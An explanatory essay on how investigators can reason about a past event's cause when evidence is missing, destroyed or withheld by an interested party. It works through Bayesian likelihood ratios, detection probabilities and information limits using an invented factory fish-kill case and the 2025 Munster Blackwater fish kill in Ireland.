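# What an origin investigation can conclude when evidence has been destroyed or withheld

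## The question and the tools for answering it

An origin investigation tries to establish which of several possible causes produced a past event, such as a disease outbreak, a chemical leak or a fire. The best-known current example concerns the origin of COVID-19. Finding no signs of a suspected cause would normally count in the suspect's favour, but often the suspect controlled the place where those signs would have been. The suspect might be a firm that keeps its own records or a state that decides who may enter a laboratory. Either is an interested party, meaning a person, firm or state that gains or loses by what the investigation concludes. An interested party's files may be empty because nothing happened or because someone removed the records.

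### Working from traces

Investigators cannot repeat last year's fire the way a chemist can repeat an experiment with a doubtful result. Lighting another fire in a similar building would only show what such fires can do. Investigators therefore have to work from traces. A trace is anything a past event left behind that someone can still examine, such as a record, a sample or a memory.

The philosopher Carol Cleland (2011), in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, describes how geologists and palaeontologists investigate past events. They begin with a puzzling set of traces and propose several rival explanations. Then they look for what she calls a smoking gun, a further trace that one explanation accounts for better than its rivals.

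Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Before 1980, palaeontologists took at least six explanations seriously, including disease, climate change, volcanoes and a meteorite, and most suspected that nobody would ever know the cause. Then Luis and Walter Alvarez measured the iridium in the thin layer of clay that marks the end of the dinosaurs' fossil record. They found 30 times as much as in the limestone on either side. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids and in the mantle, so only a meteorite or massive eruptions could explain the excess. Quartz grains from the same layer pointed to a meteorite, because they had a pattern of fractures that geologists knew only from meteor craters and the sites of nuclear explosions.

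Cleland thinks this kind of success is no accident, because a past event usually leaves far more traces than anyone needs to infer it. Philosophers call this the asymmetry of overdetermination. A fire leaves ash, scorched brick, phone calls and an insurance claim, and a few of these would be enough. She cautions that the right explanation may not be on anyone's list, and that even if it is, the smoking gun may never turn up. Investigators may also be unable to reach the traces that exist. The geologists were lucky that their clay lies all over the world and that nobody with a stake in the answer had got to it first.

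### A river below a factory

An invented case lets us put numbers on the problem. Fish die in a river downstream of a factory. The cause is either a discharge from the factory (F) or a natural loss of oxygen in the water (N), and the investigator considers the two equally probable before looking at any evidence. The factory keeps a discharge log, a daily record of what it releases into the river, but the log for the week the fish died is missing.

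Real investigators of fish deaths face much the same task. The Minnesota Department of Natural Resources' *Fish Kill Investigation Manual* (2017) defines the job as finding the most likely cause and establishing whether anyone is responsible. This is hard because dead fish often look alike whether they were poisoned or suffocated, as Meyer warns in the opening chapter of an older field manual for the US Fish and Wildlife Service (Meyer and Barclay, 1990). According to the manual, the decisive evidence in a river also may not last long.

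The invented case is simpler than a real one because exactly one of F and N is true, so evidence against either supports the other. An investigator on a real river would also have to consider disease, toxic algae, sewage and farm waste, and allow for causes nobody had thought of.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A hypothesis with a probability of 50% has odds of 1 to 1, or even odds. One with a probability of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 (80/20). The probability equals the first number in the odds divided by the sum of both, so odds of 4 to 1 give 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. The odds before a piece of evidence is considered are called the prior odds.

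What the evidence does to those odds depends on its likelihood ratio. This is how probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, then takes a very short form:

> odds of F after the evidence = prior odds of F × (probability of the evidence if F is true ÷ probability of the evidence if N is true)

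Suppose an angler saw the small fish die first. According to Meyer and Barclay, toxic substances usually kill small fish first, whereas a lack of oxygen kills the large ones first. Neither pattern is certain, so let the probability of the angler's observation be 80% if F is true and 20% if N is true (these figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4. The prior odds were 1 to 1, so the new odds are 4 to 1, and the probability of F has risen from 50% to 80%. If the angler had seen the large fish die first, the ratio would have been 20/80, or 1/4, and the probability of F would have dropped to 20%.

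Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds in the same way. Oxygen loss tends to kill at night and in the early morning, while a poisoning can begin at any hour. If the deaths began before dawn, and this had a probability of 90% under N and 45% under F, the ratio is 1/2. The odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, and the probability of F is about 67%. This multiplication is valid only if the two observations are independent given the cause. If an angler guessed the size of the fish from the hour, the calculation would count one piece of evidence twice.

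An observation that fits the suspected cause supports it only if it fits the alternatives less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) says the likelihood ratio measures how far a hypothesis "surpasses its negation as a predictor of the data". Dead fish on the bank fit a factory discharge and a loss of oxygen equally well, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

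The source of the prior odds is a separate and more contentious matter. The river case assumes them, and real records suggest that the assumption is reasonable. Meyer and Barclay report that of 409 fish kills in Missouri between 1970 and 1979, industrial operations caused 10.8% and oxygen depletion 7.3%. If these were the only two possible causes, the odds would be about 1.5 to 1 for industry, or 60%, and the angler's observation would then raise F to 86% instead of 80%. But investigators never found the cause of another 10.7% of the Missouri kills. Pollutants that wash away within hours are presumably more common among those than among the solved ones, so even good records may understate how often such pollutants kill fish. The odds form helps keep disagreement about the prior odds separate from disagreement about the evidence, because two people who start from different odds can still agree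 that the angler's report multiplies them by 4.

The missing log is harder to fit into this scheme. No one can say what likelihood ratio its pages would have had, because no one has read them. Its absence is also an observation and could have its own ratio, but that depends on how the log came to be missing.

### Five ways for evidence to be missing

| How the evidence is missing | An example from the river | Can it still turn up? |
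|---|---|---|
| It never existed | Nobody filled in the log that week | No |
| It decayed | The current carried the discharge away | Rarely, if better instruments can detect what is left |
| Nobody collected it | Fish lay on the bank and no one took any to a laboratory | Only while the material lasts |
| Someone destroyed it | A manager shredded the log | Only through copies or witnesses |
| Someone is withholding it | The factory has the log and refuses to hand it over | Yes |

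Suppression is the destruction or withholding of evidence by someone who controlled it. The other entries in the table can defeat an investigation without a culprit. In August 2025 up to 42,000 fish died in the Munster Blackwater, a river in County Cork, in the largest fish kill on record in Ireland. The agencies that investigated it concluded that an irritant had probably entered the water on 5 or 6 August, about 72 hours before anyone saw dead fish (The Irish Times, *Cause of fish kill on Blackwater river in Cork*, 2025). Anglers alerted the fisheries authority on 11 August. By then the pollutant had probably dispersed, and tests of fish tissue for 900 chemicals did not identify it.

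Free, Jeannot and van de Bund (2026) reviewed the investigation for the European Commission's research service in *The 2025 major fish kill on the Munster Blackwater, Ireland*. They considered the delay before the alarm the likely main obstacle, but also found that the agencies should have sampled water throughout the catchment over successive days. The reviewers think the agencies' initial suspicion of a fungus may have discouraged wider sampling. Some of the evidence had therefore perhaps not yet decayed when investigators arrived at the river, but nobody collected it.

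The same investigation turned up a gap rather like the missing log. A dairy, North Cork Creameries, discharges treated waste into a tributary of the Blackwater, and its licence obliges it to test samples of that waste. It did not test the sample for the 24 hours from the morning of 5 August, one of the two suspected days. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency treated this as a breach of the licence and then tried to reconstruct the day from other traces. The EPA's *Blackwater Fish Mortalities August 2025* (2025) sets out the reasoning:

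- Continuous readings of flow and acidity at the outlet showed nothing unusual on 5 August.
- Ammonia in the discharge stood at about 13 milligrams per litre on 4 August and 5.2 on 6 August. A treatment plant takes several days to recover from a shock, so a much higher peak on the day between was very unlikely.
- The agency's own samples from the tributary on 6 August showed good water, although its staff took them at an hour when the dairy was not discharging.
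- No one had reported dead or distressed fish in the tributary, which runs for 4 kilometres between the dairy's outlet and the Blackwater.

The absence of dead fish seems the strongest of these, since a poison from the dairy would have had to pass through 4 kilometres of the smaller river before reaching the larger one. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link. The dairy's test result cannot be recovered, but its loss did limited damage because there was other evidence from the same day, and the dairy did not control all of it.

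In *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back*, the philosopher Adrian Currie (2020) makes the related argument that his colleagues, when discussing the historical sciences, concentrate on information that time has erased and pay too little attention to how people generate, curate and manage data. Of the five entries in the table, only decay is purely a matter of time, while the rest depend at least partly on what somebody did or failed to do.

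The boundaries between the five are not sharp, either. The factory in the invented case might have stopped filling in its log because the manager expected bad readings. The pages would then never have existed, but the manager would still have had a motive for their absence. An outsider often cannot tell which of the five has occurred, since the log is missing whether someone shredded it or nobody kept it.

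### Four verdicts

Ordinary phrases such as "no evidence of a link" can describe several different outcomes of an investigation, so this report uses four words to distinguish them.

A hypothesis is confirmed when the evidence makes it so much more probable than its rivals that an investigator can reasonably close the case. Philosophers commonly use the word more loosely, saying that evidence confirms a hypothesis whenever it makes the hypothesis any more probable. The angler's report confirmed F in that looser sense, but it left a one-in-five chance that the factory had nothing to do with the deaths, and few people would want to fine a firm with that much doubt remaining. How much certainty to demand depends on the consequences of the answer, and Bayes' rule does not determine it. An investigator who starts from even odds and requires 95% certainty needs a combined likelihood ratio of 19.

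Evidence refutes a hypothesis when that evidence could hardly exist if the hypothesis were true. According to Meyer and Barclay, the oxygen level in a fish kill caused by oxygen depletion is below 2 parts per million, and usually below 1. If a working meter beside the fish had recorded normal oxygen throughout the night they died, those readings would refute N.

Evidence often counts against a hypothesis but falls well short of refuting it, and the hypothesis is then disfavoured. F would be disfavoured, at 20%, if the large fish had died first. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes a similar distinction in its guidance on damaged rivers, which asks investigators for evidence to "support, weaken or eliminate" low oxygen as a candidate cause. "Weaken" corresponds to disfavouring a hypothesis and "eliminate" to refuting it.

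A question is undetermined when the obtainable evidence does not favour one hypothesis enough to settle it. The term describes the question, not any one hypothesis, so a question can be undetermined even when one hypothesis is well ahead. For example, if the standard is 95% and all the obtainable evidence puts F at 80% and N at 20%, N is disfavoured but the cause of the deaths is still undetermined.

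The Blackwater case shows why precise wording matters. The Irish Times' *Dairy firm suspended over pollution is allowed to restart operations* (2026) described the dairy as "cleared of involvement" in the fish kill. The Irish agency's own wording was more cautious. Its reasons make a strong case that the dairy was not the source, but they do not disprove that it was. Free and colleagues call the cause of the fish kill "undetermined", and excluding one suspected source did not change that.

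When an interested party may have suppressed missing evidence, there are two questions, which people often confuse. The first is how much the missing evidence could have changed the odds, and whether other evidence can make up for it. The second is whether its absence is itself evidence. Suppose a factory suspected of poisoning a river has lost its logs. If guilty and innocent factories lose their logs equally often, the loss has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no reason to suspect this factory. The loss becomes stronger evidence of guilt the more often guilty factories lose their logs relative to innocent ones.

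## When finding nothing counts against a hypothesis

Missing logs are less common than searches that find no sign of a suspected cause. People disagree about whether such a search counts against the hypothesis. Those who think it doesn't often quote the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". The astronomer Carl Sagan used it against the argument that there is no intelligent life on other planets because nobody has found any. In 2002 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, applied it to banned weapons in Iraq. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) discusses both examples and argues that the slogan is false under plausible assumptions.

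Geologists argued over the same point a century earlier. In 1894 Henry Howorth wrote to *Nature* about erratics, boulders unlike the local rock. Most geologists thought that ice had carried them to England, but Howorth suggested that Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors. A glacier leaves a bank of debris, called a terminal moraine, where its advance ends, and Howorth asked where the moraine was. Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 that geologists might already have found it. He added that there could have been an ice sheet even without a moraine, because "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". He credited the remark to another geologist, Dugald Bell, but Sheppard's letter is its earliest known use in print.

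Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some of his colleagues believed that the sea had once covered the land and that floating ice had dropped the boulders as it melted. Bell answered that the sea would have left traces in countless places across the country, and that the few reported traces probably had other causes. He also rejected the explanation that glaciers had later scraped the rest away.

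Bell's two arguments can both be right, though they may seem inconsistent. A search could easily miss one moraine, but it could hardly miss every trace of a sea that covered the country. The two cases differ in detection probability, the chance that a given search would have found the evidence if the hypothesis were true.

### Why a failed search must count for something

Let H be a hypothesis and E a finding that would support it. Before the search, the investigator knows that it will either produce E or fail to. The present probability of H is then an average of the two probabilities it could have afterwards, each weighted by the chance of that outcome:

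> P(H) = P(H after finding E) × P(finding E) + P(H after not finding E) × P(not finding E)

The present probability of a hypothesis H is a weighted average of its probability if a search finds evidence E and its probability if the search doesn't. So if finding E would raise the probability of H, not finding E must lower it, unless the search was certain to succeed or certain to fail. The philosopher Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle": an experiment that has a chance of supporting a hypothesis must also have a chance of counting against it.

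Rearranging the equation gives the size of the drop:

> drop after not finding E = rise after finding E × (P(finding E) ÷ P(not finding E))

In the river case, suppose an independent laboratory tests the dead fish for a chemical that the factory uses. The test detects the chemical in 80% of cases if the factory is to blame (F) and gives a false positive in 5% if it is not (N). A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 80/5 = 16 and raises the probability of F by 44 points, from 50% to 94%. Before the test, the chance of a positive is 42.5%, halfway between 80% and 5%. A negative therefore lowers the probability of F by 44 × 42.5/57.5, or about 33 points, to 17%. The odds form is a quicker way to calculate this. A negative has a probability of 20% under F and 95% under N, so its likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.95 = 0.21, which changes even odds to 0.21 to 1, or 17%.

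Now suppose the fish reach the laboratory so late that the test would detect the chemical in only 10% of cases, with the same rate of false positives. The ratio for a negative result is 0.90/0.95 = 0.95, and the probability of F falls from 50% to 49%. The slogan is still technically false, but a drop of one percentage point wouldn't change anyone's decision. Independent and honest searches can easily be this weak. The Irish agency's sampling below the dairy may have been, because the dairy was not discharging at the time.

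Starting from even odds, clearing the factory with 95% certainty requires a likelihood ratio of 1/19. With 5% false positives, a single negative achieves this only if the detection probability is at least 95%. Repeating a weaker test can also achieve this if the results are independent. Two negatives are enough if the test detects the chemical 80% of the time, and 55 are enough if it detects it 10% of the time. But results for fish from the same bank are unlikely to be independent. If the chemical broke down in all of them over the same warm weekend, the 55th negative adds almost nothing to the first.

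### Missing fossils and missing pots

The philosopher Elliott Sober worked out how strongly a failed search for fossils counts against common ancestry. Suppose two living species look as though they might share an ancestor, and an expedition searches for a fossil intermediate in form between them. Finding one would favour common ancestry over separate ancestry, so by the risk principle, failing to find one must favour separate ancestry.

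The expedition could succeed only if an intermediate form lived, at least one specimen fossilized, and someone dug in the right place. Common ancestry makes the first condition more probable. But if the form did exist, its fossils are about as hard to find under either hypothesis, and very few animals fossilize at all. Finding nothing is therefore nearly as probable under common ancestry as under separate ancestry. Sober concluded that people who repeat the slogan should make the weaker claim that absence of evidence is often very weak evidence of absence.

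Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, calculates how strongly finding nothing counts against a hypothesis, then asks why archaeologists, unlike palaeontologists, so often argue from what they have not found. He divides the probability of finding nothing if the hypothesis is false by the probability of finding nothing if it is true, so a ratio above 1 counts against the hypothesis. He allows a 10% chance that a trace exists even if the hypothesis is false. If the search has a 10% chance of finding any trace that exists, as might be the case for a rare fossil, the ratio is 1.1. A single walk across the surface of a site, with a 20% chance of finding a trace, gives just over 1.2, and a careful excavation, with an 80% chance, gives nearly 5.

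Finding nothing in an excavation can be good evidence that a site was unoccupied, because people leave a lot of durable rubbish. Wallach cites an estimate that early humans made between 10 and 100 stone tools per person per year. In the 1930s Judith Marquet-Krause dug at Et-Tell in Palestine, which most scholars took to be the biblical city of Ai, and found essentially nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. Many of them accepted that the biblical account of the city's conquest could not be right. A second archaeologist dug there thirty years later and confirmed the gap. A few stray sherds had turned up, but pottery gets moved over the centuries, and nobody thought a handful of sherds was evidence of a town.

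However, an excavation provides evidence only about the ground it covers. For many years archaeologists believed that people had reached the Americas no earlier than about 13,500 years ago, partly because so many digs had found nothing older. Discoveries at other sites have since put that date in serious doubt. Each dig may well have been thorough, and the mistake, if there was one, was generalizing from the sites searched to two continents. Investigators likewise have to ask whether the negative animal tests in Wuhan support any conclusion about animals that weren't tested.

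### Reasons without objective evidence

Strevens thinks that Sober's reading makes people who endorse the slogan sound disingenuous, so he proposes another. On his reading, a failed search may give someone a reason to doubt a hypothesis without giving science objective evidence against it. He counts evidence as objective to the degree that investigators agree on its likelihood ratio.

A simpler question is whether a particular intermediate form ever lived. Everyone agrees that if it did not, the probability of finding no fossil of it is about 1. The other half of the ratio, the probability of finding nothing if the form did live, is harder to estimate. It depends on the animal's habitat, habits and predators, on how its bones might have fossilized, and on whether the expedition would have found them. Palaeontologists who disagree about these will also disagree about the ratio. They can all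 accept that finding nothing counts a little against the form having lived, but they still cannot settle whether to conclude that it never lived or that nobody has dug enough.

Strevens argues that finding a fossil is more objective evidence than failing to find one, even though the two chances add up to 1 and are therefore equally uncertain. His reason is that a form that never existed cannot leave a fossil, so a genuine specimen proves that it existed, however small a chance anyone had given the expedition. Something similar holds for common ancestry. The uncertain chances of fossilisation and discovery appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio for a find, so they cancel, but they do not cancel in the ratio for a failure.

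Taken strictly, this view implies that a fruitless search is never scientific evidence that something does not exist, unless the search covers every possible place. Strevens calls that "a rather extreme doctrine" and says that he is interpreting the slogan, not defending it. Wallach replies that archaeologists seldom face the problem in this form, because they agree that a settled population leaves plenty of recognisable remains. When a good excavation finds none, there are few other explanations left to argue about.

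Wallach's reply seems right, though agreeing on the exact ratio matters less than either of them suggests. If one person gives a dig a 95% chance of detecting a settlement and another gives it 99%, their ratios differ by a factor of five, but starting from even odds, both will conclude from an empty dig that there is at least a 95% chance nobody lived there. Disagreement is a bigger problem when one person says 10% and another says 80%, because the first has learned almost nothing and the second has substantial evidence against the settlement. In an origin investigation, the only people who know how good the search was may also have the most to lose from it.

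### Bear tracks, timetables and picnics

Stephens illustrates his argument with a cabin in the snow. If there are no bear tracks outside, a bear has probably not visited. This inference assumes that the person making it was not already certain whether a bear had visited, that tracks are more probable if a bear came than if none did, and that the person takes account of everything else they know.

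The last of these matters most when someone may have tampered with the evidence. Suppose a friend is staying at the cabin and likes to cover up bear tracks. The snow will now be smooth whether or not a bear came, the ratio is 1, and the smooth snow is no longer evidence of anything. Stephens considers his assumptions plausible for the search for weapons in Iraq, but a government that might be hiding weapons looks a good deal like the friend. (He supposes that the person in the cabin knows about the friend beforehand. Inventing a friend after seeing the smooth snow is a different move and makes the bear hypothesis more complicated.)

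He also points out that finding nothing counts against a hypothesis only if someone has looked. Somebody who stays in bed will see no tracks whether a bear came or not, and a drug nobody has studied for side effects will have no known ones whether it causes them or not. Strevens sets aside similar cases, such as an expedition whose truck breaks down on the way to the fossil fields.

People reasonably believe that a drug is safe when good trials have found no side effects, yet logic textbooks condemn the "argument from ignorance", whose stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn, who were studying fallacies, argued in 2004 that the two arguments differ in their probabilities. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir restated the account and tested it further in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (2005).

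Hahn and colleagues describe a test by its sensitivity and its selectivity. Sensitivity, another name for the detection probability, is the probability of a positive result if the drug is toxic. Selectivity is the probability of a negative result if the drug is harmless. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, a positive is more convincing than a negative whenever selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. The laboratory test in the river case has a sensitivity of 80% and a selectivity of 95%, so a positive makes F 94% probable, while a negative makes N only 83% probable. Hahn and colleagues say that many clinical and psychological tests are like this. The common feeling that negative results are weaker evidence therefore has some basis, but it depends on the test. A negative would be more convincing than a positive if the test rarely missed anything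 but gave many false alarms.

Investigators can judge records in much the same way, by how complete they are. A railway timetable lists every stop, so if Hatfield is not on it, the train does not stop there. Hahn and colleagues contrast this with a staff picnic whose organiser reports that a colleague, Smith, "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, this is no evidence that he is coming, but if everyone has replied, he is. The more people have replied, the more confident the organiser should be. This degree of completeness is called epistemic closure.

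In one of their experiments, 72 students judged arguments about a train timetable, a library catalogue, hospital notes and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. The students always found negative evidence less convincing than a plain positive statement, but how much less depended on the kind of record. The treaty example is closest to an origin investigation, because the governments that signed it would try to keep it out of the newspapers.

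### The argument from silence

Historians face the same difficulty when a source doesn't mention an event. Inferring from this that the event never happened is called an argument from silence. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, lists the conditions for such an argument that John Lange drew from handbooks of historical method in 1966. There must be a surviving document that does not mention the event. Its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author could not have overlooked.

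A document that met all these conditions would be as good as a timetable, but few do. Lange thought historians should judge each silence individually, and he called for a historian and a probability specialist to work out guidelines together. In 2014 the philosopher Timothy McGrew supplied a probabilistic version of the argument from silence. In *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, Milstead explains that the historian considers three probabilities: that the author noticed the event if it happened, that he wrote it down if he noticed it, and that the record survived and is now known to historians if he wrote it down.

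Multiplying the probabilities that the author noticed the event, that he would have recorded it and that the record would have survived gives an estimate of the detection probability. If each is 90%, the product is 73%, and silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 67%, the product is 30%, and silence raises that probability from 50% to only 59%. A historian could therefore think each of the three more likely than not and still learn very little from the silence. Wallach reports McGrew's view that for historical texts the product is typically small and the argument from silence has very little force.

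Silence is even weaker evidence when it is known only second-hand. Milstead examines a Victorian argument that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own writings are lost, so the argument relied on Eusebius, a later church historian, who does not report that Papias mentioned either Gospel. This leaves six probabilities to multiply, three for each man. Even if each is 60%, they raise the probability of the conclusion only from 50% to about 51%.

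Investigators who rely on someone's summary of a file add a step to the inference, because evidence missing from the summary may still be in the file. Sherlock Holmes made the same kind of inference when he concluded that a horse thief was no stranger because the stable dog did not bark. As Duncan points out, nobody had told Holmes that the dog was silent; he had only noticed that no one mentioned a bark. The dog might also have been asleep, or drugged like the stable boy. Duncan concludes that such arguments depend heavily on whether the audience accepts the arguer as an expert, since no one can put a number on how reliably a dog barks. Expertise does help, but less so when the expert works for someone with an interest in the conclusion.

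In the river case, suppose the factory's log for the week had survived and contained no entry for a discharge. McGrew's questions would then be whether the instruments would have registered a discharge, whether somebody would have written it down, and whether the page would have lasted until the investigator saw it. Unlike Eusebius, who had no reason to fear what Papias might have written, the factory has a stake in the answer, and it controls what is written down and whether the page is kept.

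### Four negatives from the river

The laboratory's negative result counted heavily against the hypothesis at an 80% detection rate and hardly at all at 10%. In both cases, though, the investigator knew that a competent person had looked and had no reason to lie. The last two rows of the table drop those assumptions. All the figures start from even odds.

| What the investigator has | Probability if F is true | Probability if N is true | Likelihood ratio | Probability of F afterwards |
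|---|---|---|---|---|
| A negative from an independent test with 80% detection | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 17% |
| A negative from the same test with 10% detection | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 49% |
| No test, for reasons unrelated to the cause | The same under both | The same under both | 1 | 50% |
| The factory's report of its own negative | 76% | 98.5% | 0.77 | 44% |

In the third row nobody tested the fish, perhaps because the laboratory was shut for a public holiday. It was equally likely to be shut whichever cause was at work, so the ratio is exactly 1. A press officer could truthfully announce that there is no evidence of the chemical in the fish, and the announcement should change nobody's mind. (If the test did not take place because someone feared the result, the reason is no longer unrelated to the cause and the ratio may not be 1.)

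In the fourth row, the factory runs the test itself, with 80% detection and 5% false positives, and tells the investigator that the result was negative. Suppose it would admit to a positive result only 30% of the time and would otherwise report a negative. If F is true, the investigator hears "negative" 76% of the time, either because the test misses the chemical (20%) or because it finds the chemical and the factory conceals this (80% × 70% = 56%). If N is true, the investigator hears "negative" 98.5% of the time, either because the test is negative (95%) or because the factory conceals a false positive (5% × 70% = 3.5%). The ratio is 0.76/0.985 = 0.77, so the probability of F falls only to 44%.

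The laboratory work is the same in the first and fourth rows, but the chance that the investigator would have heard about a positive is now 80% × 30% = 24%. Unreliable reporting therefore makes a good test a poor one for the investigator's purposes. If the factory would admit to a positive half the time, the ratio would be 0.62, and at 90% it would be 0.29. If the factory would never admit to one, the ratio would be 1, and its report would be no more informative than if nobody had run the test.

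A positive report from the same factory would be as strong evidence for F as one from the independent laboratory. The investigator would hear one 24% of the time under F and 1.5% of the time under N, which again gives a ratio of 16. The doubt about the factory's honesty cancels because it reduces both percentages by the same factor, much as the doubt about fossilisation did for Strevens. This assumes that the factory is equally likely to disclose a positive whichever cause is true and never invents one, which seems reasonable when a positive would incriminate it.

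The last two rows are examples of an unverifiable absence, a reported or apparent lack of evidence that outsiders cannot check because nobody searched, because they had no access to the search, or because no one can repeat it now. Such an absence counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the search or report would have come out differently if the hypothesis were true. It can still be informative, as the factory's statement moved F by six points and would have moved it further if lying had been more dangerous.

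In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) model where a figure like 30% might come from. In their model, people whose interests conflict with what they believe lie when nothing obliges them to be accurate, and stay silent when lying carries a penalty. They tested it on 325 British adults, who read about a politician ignoring a question about whether a tax reform had worked. The question was asked either by a journalist in the street or in a parliament where lying was illegal. Participants read more into the politician's silence in parliament, as the model predicted. For the factory, this suggests that a denial in a sworn statement deserves more weight than the same denial in a press release, since a guilty manager under oath might prefer to make no statement.

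### When nobody knows the detection probability

All these ratios depend on the figures assumed in the river case. On a real river, an investigator may have little idea whether the test would have detected the chemical. Lange thought that historians would find such probabilities difficult, if not impossible, to determine and would have to keep relying on their hunches.

Milstead suggests using a range from the strongest to the weakest value anyone could reasonably defend. If the laboratory test's detection probability is between 10% and 80%, a negative result leaves F between 49% and 17%. The investigator then knows that the result counts against the factory's guilt, but not how strongly. This is awkward to put in a report, but it is more honest than picking a single figure, and it shows that the two sides should be arguing about the detection probability.

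The investigator can also average over the range, but further negatives from the same test then count for less than the first. Suppose the investigator thinks it equally probable that the test detects 80% of cases or 10%. The average is 45%, so a negative has a ratio of 0.55/0.95 = 0.58 and the probability of F falls to 37%. If F is true, that negative raises the chance that the test detects only 10% of cases from 50% to 82%. A second negative from the same laboratory therefore has a ratio of only 0.81. Ten negatives in a row would still leave F at 23%, whereas an investigator who multiplied by 0.58 each time would put it below 1%.

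It is better to measure the detection probability where possible. The investigator could expose live fish of the same species to the factory's chemical, leave their bodies in the river for as long as the originals lay there, and send them to the laboratory unlabelled and mixed with clean ones. If the laboratory found the chemical in 16 of 20 exposed fish, the figure of 80% would have some support. Nobody can test the factory's honesty this way, although its record of admitting past discharges might be a rough guide.

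Geologists look at what has survived from before and after a gap in the rock record. Rocks that indicate plate movement survive from around 1.9 billion years ago and from the last billion years, but they are largely missing in between. The geologist Robert Stern argues that if the older rocks could last until today, rocks from the middle period could have too, and he concludes that the plates barely moved during that time. His argument works only if destruction was much the same throughout, so critics can reply that something unusual may have destroyed the rocks from the middle period.

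The same reasoning applies to the missing log. If the pages for the weeks before and after the fish died are all in the file, clean and legible, then damp and mice are a poor explanation for the gap. The geologists also inferred from good preservation on either side of a gap that nothing had been there. That inference is much less safe for a factory log, because a manager who removes a page usually knows what is on it, while erosion removes rock regardless of the evidence it contains.

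## How much destroyed evidence takes away

Suppose the investigator learns that a manager shredded the log page for the week the fish died. The investigator can still work out how much the page could have contributed and how much of that contribution other evidence might replace. The answer depends more on how the other evidence was produced than on how much of it there is.

### The ceiling set by a lost record

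An intact page would not have been conclusive either, because instruments fail and clerks miscopy figures. If the log matches the true cause 95% of the time, the page has a 95% chance of showing a large discharge when the factory is to blame (F) and a 5% chance when the cause is natural (N). A page showing a large discharge would then have a likelihood ratio of 95/5 = 19, which raises the probability of F from 50% to 95%.

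That ratio belongs to one particular reading of the page. To put a value on a record before anyone has read it, information theorists use mutual information, which measures how much, on average, people learn about one thing by observing another. Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel give the formula in a paper on what the present can reveal about the past (Sober and Steel (2013), *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*). For the cause C and the log L it is:

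> I(C;L) = sum of P(C and L) × log [P(C and L) ÷ (P(C) × P(L))]

The sum runs over every combination of a cause and a reading. If the log were independent of the cause, every fraction would equal 1, its logarithm would be 0, and the log would carry no information. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the information an investigator needs to decide with certainty between two equally probable causes. In the river case, the log and the cause agree 95% of the time, when the fraction is 0.475/0.25 = 1.9, and disagree 5% of the time, when it is 0.025/0.25 = 0.1. The log therefore carries 0.95 × 0.926 − 0.05 × 3.32 = 0.71 bits.

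Suppose a clerk read the page before the manager shredded it, and has a 70% chance of recalling correctly whether it showed a discharge. If F is true, the clerk reports a discharge 68% of the time, either because the page showed one and the clerk remembers it correctly (95% × 70% = 66.5%) or because the page wrongly showed none and the clerk misremembers it (5% × 30% = 1.5%). If N is true, the clerk reports a discharge 32% of the time. The ratio is 68/32, or about 2.1, and the clerk's memory provides about 0.10 bits of information.

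Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. The data-processing inequality is a theorem about chains in which a cause affects a record and the record affects something later, such as the clerk's memory W:

> if C → L → W, then I(C;W) ≤ I(C;L)

A trace that exists only as a consequence of a lost record cannot carry more information about the cause than the record did. Sober and Steel's version adds that the trace cannot carry more information about the cause than it carries about the record, which for this clerk is 0.12 bits. The theorem's one condition is that, once we know what was on the page, the true cause makes no further difference to what the clerk remembers. A perfect photocopy would carry the full 0.71 bits.

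The investigator might try to make up for the loss by finding more clerks who read the page. Suppose there are several, their memory errors are independent, and all recall a discharge.

| Number of clerks | Likelihood ratio | Probability of F | Ratio if wrongly multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 68% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 81% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 14.9 | 94% | 43 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 95% | 1,878 |

Adding more clerks cannot raise the ratio above 19. Ten clerks leave almost no doubt about what was on the page, but their memories cannot reduce the 5% chance that the page itself was wrong. An investigator who forgot this and multiplied ten ratios of 2.1 together would conclude that the factory was almost certainly guilty.

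Clever analysis of the clerks' statements cannot raise the ceiling either. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, states, "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data." But the ceiling depends on what a trace contains, and people may not have read all of it yet, so a better instrument can extract more from an old sample without exceeding the ceiling.

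### Evidence by another route

The angler who saw the small fish die first was reporting from the river and had never read the log, so the report's likelihood ratio of 4 multiplies whatever ratio the clerks provide. Ten clerks and the angler together give a ratio of about 76, or a probability of 99%, which is higher than the log alone could have given. Even weak evidence adds up quickly when it comes from separate sources. Four traces, each only as informative as one clerk's memory but independent of the log and of one another, would have a combined ratio of 20.

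When a record is lost, an investigator should therefore look for witnesses to the event before looking for more people who saw the record. Ireland's environmental agency took a similar approach on the Blackwater, using flow readings and its own water samples to reconstruct what happened on the day the dairy failed to test.

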